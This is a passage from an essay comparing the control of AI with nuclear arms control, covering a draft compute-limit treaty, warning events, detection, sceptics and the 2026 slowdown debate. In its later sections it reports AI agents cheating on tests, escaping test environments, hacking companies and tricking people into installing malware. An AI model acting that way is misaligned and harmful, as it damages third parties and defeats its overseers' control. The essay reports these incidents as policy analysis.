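Campaigners who want to prevent superintelligence have drafted a full international treaty that cites the 1963 ban among its precedents. They also cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which listed by name the ships to be scrapped, and the 1991 agreement that capped the superpowers' deployed warheads at 6,000 each. The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations that may be used in training, the process in which a model learns from data.

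The last column below gives the number of chips needed to finish the training in a month if each carries out 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

| Operations in training | Rule in the draft | Chips needed for a month |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10²² | No oversight | Fewer than about 10 |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The country reports it beforehand, and an international agency may monitor or halt it | About 10 to 1,000 |
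| More than 10²⁴ | Banned, unless the agency's council makes an exception | More than about 1,000 |

Developers in the middle range would have to hand over their training code. They could go ahead if the agency did not answer within 30 days, although the agency could extend the deadline.

This proposal is closer to the complete test ban that governments failed to agree on than to the 1963 treaty, which needed no agency. An agency that reads a company's code and halts its work would be far more intrusive than the handful of inspections that Khrushchev refused. The fixed limits on computing operations also resemble the 150-kiloton cap on nuclear tests agreed in 1974. But a kiloton is always the same amount of energy, while better methods let developers build more capable systems with the same number of operations. The draft therefore lets the agency change the limits.

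Some supporters of an AI treaty think it is too early to argue about such details. They say countries need to agree on a goal, as trade negotiators do, before bargaining over the rules. Governments began work on a pandemic treaty in 2021 without agreeing on its aim, and ended with few firm commitments. By contrast, these supporters argue, the nuclear powers shared the aim of avoiding nuclear war and built up a series of treaties around it. The Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put all atomic weapons under international control, failed because it tried to work out the whole solution in advance.

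The test ban negotiations support only part of this argument. Eisenhower and Khrushchev both said they wanted testing to end, but their governments still disagreed over how many inspectors could visit Siberia. In 1963 the governments agreed on a rule even though they had different goals, including reducing fallout, isolating China and keeping the bomb from West Germany. Disagreement over details is therefore a poor reason to refuse talks, but once talks begin, the details may decide whether they succeed. Countries that want an AI treaty for different reasons may still agree on a rule.

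### When a disaster leads to an agreement

Many people expect governments to act on AI only after a warning event, an incident that does limited harm and makes a larger danger credible. Past accidents suggest that how governments respond to such an event depends heavily on what is already in place.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radioactivity, the harm stayed within the United States, and no treaty followed. In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union exploded and spread fallout across Europe. Within five months, countries had agreed on two conventions, one on warning their neighbours about nuclear accidents and one on helping each other afterwards. The International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and had experts and lawyers, and the Soviet Union was a member.

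Governments took longer to protect the ozone layer. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain industrial gases could destroy it, and industry resisted regulation for a decade. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the gases. By then the United Nations had done preparatory work for negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont had developed substitutes it could sell. Covid-19 was a far greater shock, but the pandemic agreement it led to took more than three years to negotiate, has no enforcement power and does not include the United States.

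These cases suggest that a warning event is more likely to lead to an agreement if:

- its cause is clear;
- the harm crosses borders;
- an existing institution can draft the rules;
- a workable remedy is ready;
- the main governments or industries do not expect to lose too much.

This list is only a rough guide, because the cases are few and famous and the conditions overlap, but it fits Castle Bravo. Everyone knew what had caused the fallout, and it had injured people from another country, but no remedy was ready that both superpowers would accept, and the treaty came nine years later.

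The OpenAI breach of July 2026 met fewer of the conditions. Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion, but OpenAI took several more days to connect it to its own tests. If the company had missed or hidden the connection, the cause might have remained uncertain. The damage was limited, and the signatories themselves said that the tools for slowing AI did not exist.

A small accident can still help create the institutions that are needed after a later one. After Three Mile Island, American power companies set up a body through which they inspected one another's plants and compared safety records. After Chernobyl, the industry copied it worldwide.

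### Where AI differs from the bomb

The Los Alamos physicists had equations for nuclear reactions and radiation, and the main unknown was a cross section on which theory set an upper limit. Nobody has an equivalent theory of when an AI system will act against its makers' wishes. Pachocki, whose job is to build such systems, wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend.)

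Without such a theory, the Los Alamos method of exaggerating every danger stops working, because assuming that an AI is as capable and as hostile as possible already assumes the catastrophe. The dispute over fallout is a closer comparison, since scientists then had to extrapolate from large doses to small ones, and for AI they must extrapolate from limited incidents to very large ones.

Trinity was also a single event with a date, so the physicists knew which decision their calculation had to precede, and there were only two possible outcomes, depending on whether the air ignited. AI developers have the advantage of improving their systems step by step and being able to test each model before building a stronger one. But a gradual process offers no obvious moment to stop, and a safe record with weaker models is limited evidence about stronger ones. Gibbons also cites two writers in *Foreign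 Affairs* who argue that releasing a powerful tool that anyone can use and improve has no parallel in nuclear weapons.

In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency, notes the common objection that governments controlled the dangerous nuclear technologies of the 1950s, while companies lead the development of AI. This difference removes some of the problems of wartime secrecy, because outsiders can test released models, and the victim of the OpenAI breach detected it independently. But companies have a financial reason to play down danger, much as the wartime scientists had a patriotic one. Gibbons compares the head of an AI company, who can decide alone to release a model that others could use to harm millions, to an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. Ord objected similarly to letting a few physicists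 decide for everyone that Trinity was safe.

By July 2026, the contrast between governments and companies was already less clear. Nolan reports that export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and that officials made OpenAI delay and restrict one of its models. Governments can therefore intervene when they choose, although the rules they used were unclear.

Detection is the hardest problem for an AI treaty, because computation produces none of the tremors or debris that reveal a nuclear explosion. By the estimate in the table, about 1,000 chips could reach the draft treaty's upper limit in a month, and they would fit in part of an ordinary building.

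Chips are easier to watch, and McNamara suggests that governments could track those used to train AI, as they track uranium and plutonium. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the Rand Corporation, argues that nuclear-style rules could suit AI if it threatens broad harm, takes great resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that someone can monitor. The largest training projects meet the last two conditions, but a finished model may not, because people can copy it. If dangerous AI becomes cheap and widely available, Vermeer thinks the rules for genetic engineering would be a better guide.

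Röhrlich accepts many of these differences but doubts that the nuclear case was ever as clear-cut as the comparison assumes. Countries argued for decades over where peaceful nuclear work ended and weapons work began. She also finds that the controls governments were willing to accept were not always the most reliable ones. The 1963 treaty, for example, exempted underground tests.

### The case against the warnings

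The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create the superintelligent AI they fear. In his New York Times essay *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, he accuses the companies of "doom trolling" because they describe the harm their products will do while acting as if they could not prevent it. Newport sees a danger, however, in the AI agents that companies are building now, which work for long periods with powerful tools and no supervision. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he proposes that companies stop racing to build these agents.

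People who disagree with Newport about superintelligence could still support his remedy, because it does not depend on his forecast. That forecast is harder to defend after 2026. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, had argued that AI companies were "not very close" to a system that could threaten humanity, and that policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent risks. Since then, models have found security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades and have broken into companies without being told to. These events make it much harder to be confident that superintelligence is far away, though they are not proof that it is coming soon.

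A different objection is that the warnings are too vague to assess. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, starts from a standard formula:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Hazard is the probability of a harmful event, exposure is the value of what it could damage, and vulnerability is how badly the event would damage it. In warnings about extinction, the exposure is everyone, but Benthall finds the other two terms undefined. If AI helps someone design a deadly virus, the direct hazard is the virus, and disease experts have to judge whether such a virus is possible. If it is, someone may eventually make one without AI, so governments should strengthen public health and hold people liable for making dangerous viruses by any method. If the fear is that AI will dominate humanity, Benthall wants research on how people have resisted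 domination before and whether they could cut off an AI's chips and electricity.

The ignition concern would have passed Benthall's test. Teller named the reaction, the fuel and the way it would spread, so his colleagues could check the idea. Many warnings about AI are much less specific. But Benthall's formula shows why AI can matter even when it is not the direct hazard. If AI lets thousands of people design a virus that only a few experts could have designed before, it raises the probability of an attack. It may also make the attack happen sooner, before anyone has built the defences he recommends.

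The estimates of the danger are also hard to compare. Tegmark's 90 per cent applies if someone builds a highly advanced AI. An Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" in the next ten years at more than 10 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. That figure also depends on whether anyone builds such a system in that time. Neither estimate is based on measured quantities in the way LA-602 was.

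A guess can still justify a closer look. Fermi's estimate of a ten per cent chance of a chain reaction was also a guess, and the right response was a cheap experiment. Very expensive measures are harder to justify with a guess, and slowing AI would be expensive. Axios reports that about 40 per cent of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI.

Sceptics also question the motives behind the warnings. Benthall points out that the warnings returned when AI companies were about to sell shares to the public, and a company may gain from making its product sound immensely powerful. That suspicion is less convincing when the warnings come from people who have left the companies. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone. His post drew more than 150 million views within days. The journalist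 Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon did not explain what anyone should do about the danger.

### Whether AI in 2026 is still "before harm"

AI systems had done some harm by the autumn of 2026. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), American state lawmakers listed reports of AI agents that had schemed to cheat on tests, hacked real companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. They called these events "a warning shot to us all".

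The harm people fear most, a permanent loss of human control, remains speculative, but the incidents make one part of it less so. Someone could doubt that a model would break out of its test environment and attack third parties to complete a task, until OpenAI's models did so in 2026. The incidents did not show that an AI system could resist a determined effort to stop it, since Hugging Face contained the intrusion on its own.

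This puts AI somewhere between the two nuclear cases. The ignition concern rested on theory alone, while the people of Rongelap had already suffered, at a much higher dose, the kind of harm that scientists feared for everyone else. A break-in to steal test answers is evidence of behaviour that could become dangerous in a more capable system, but it is not a milder case of the feared harm, human extinction.

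The incidents led to action, most of it voluntary. OpenAI paused parts of its development of advanced models. Some safety experts told Fortune that the breach may have crossed the "critical" threshold at which the company had pledged to stop development until it had better controls, but OpenAI did not confirm this. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. Other company leaders made their own commitments, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses. China dismissed the idea as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

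The main American objection to slowing down is that China would catch up. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI, and that this matters more than a lead of a few months in research. He expects this advantage to become more important as AI does more of the research, provided that export controls keep advanced chips out of China.

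At the end of November, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in a second essay. Lifland (2026) replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in one country cannot be enough. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refuses, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as the competition allows.

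The nuclear powers acted in the same order in 1958, and their pause in testing held for almost three years without inspections. When testing resumed, American instruments detected it almost immediately, but a laboratory that secretly resumed AI research could go unnoticed for much longer.
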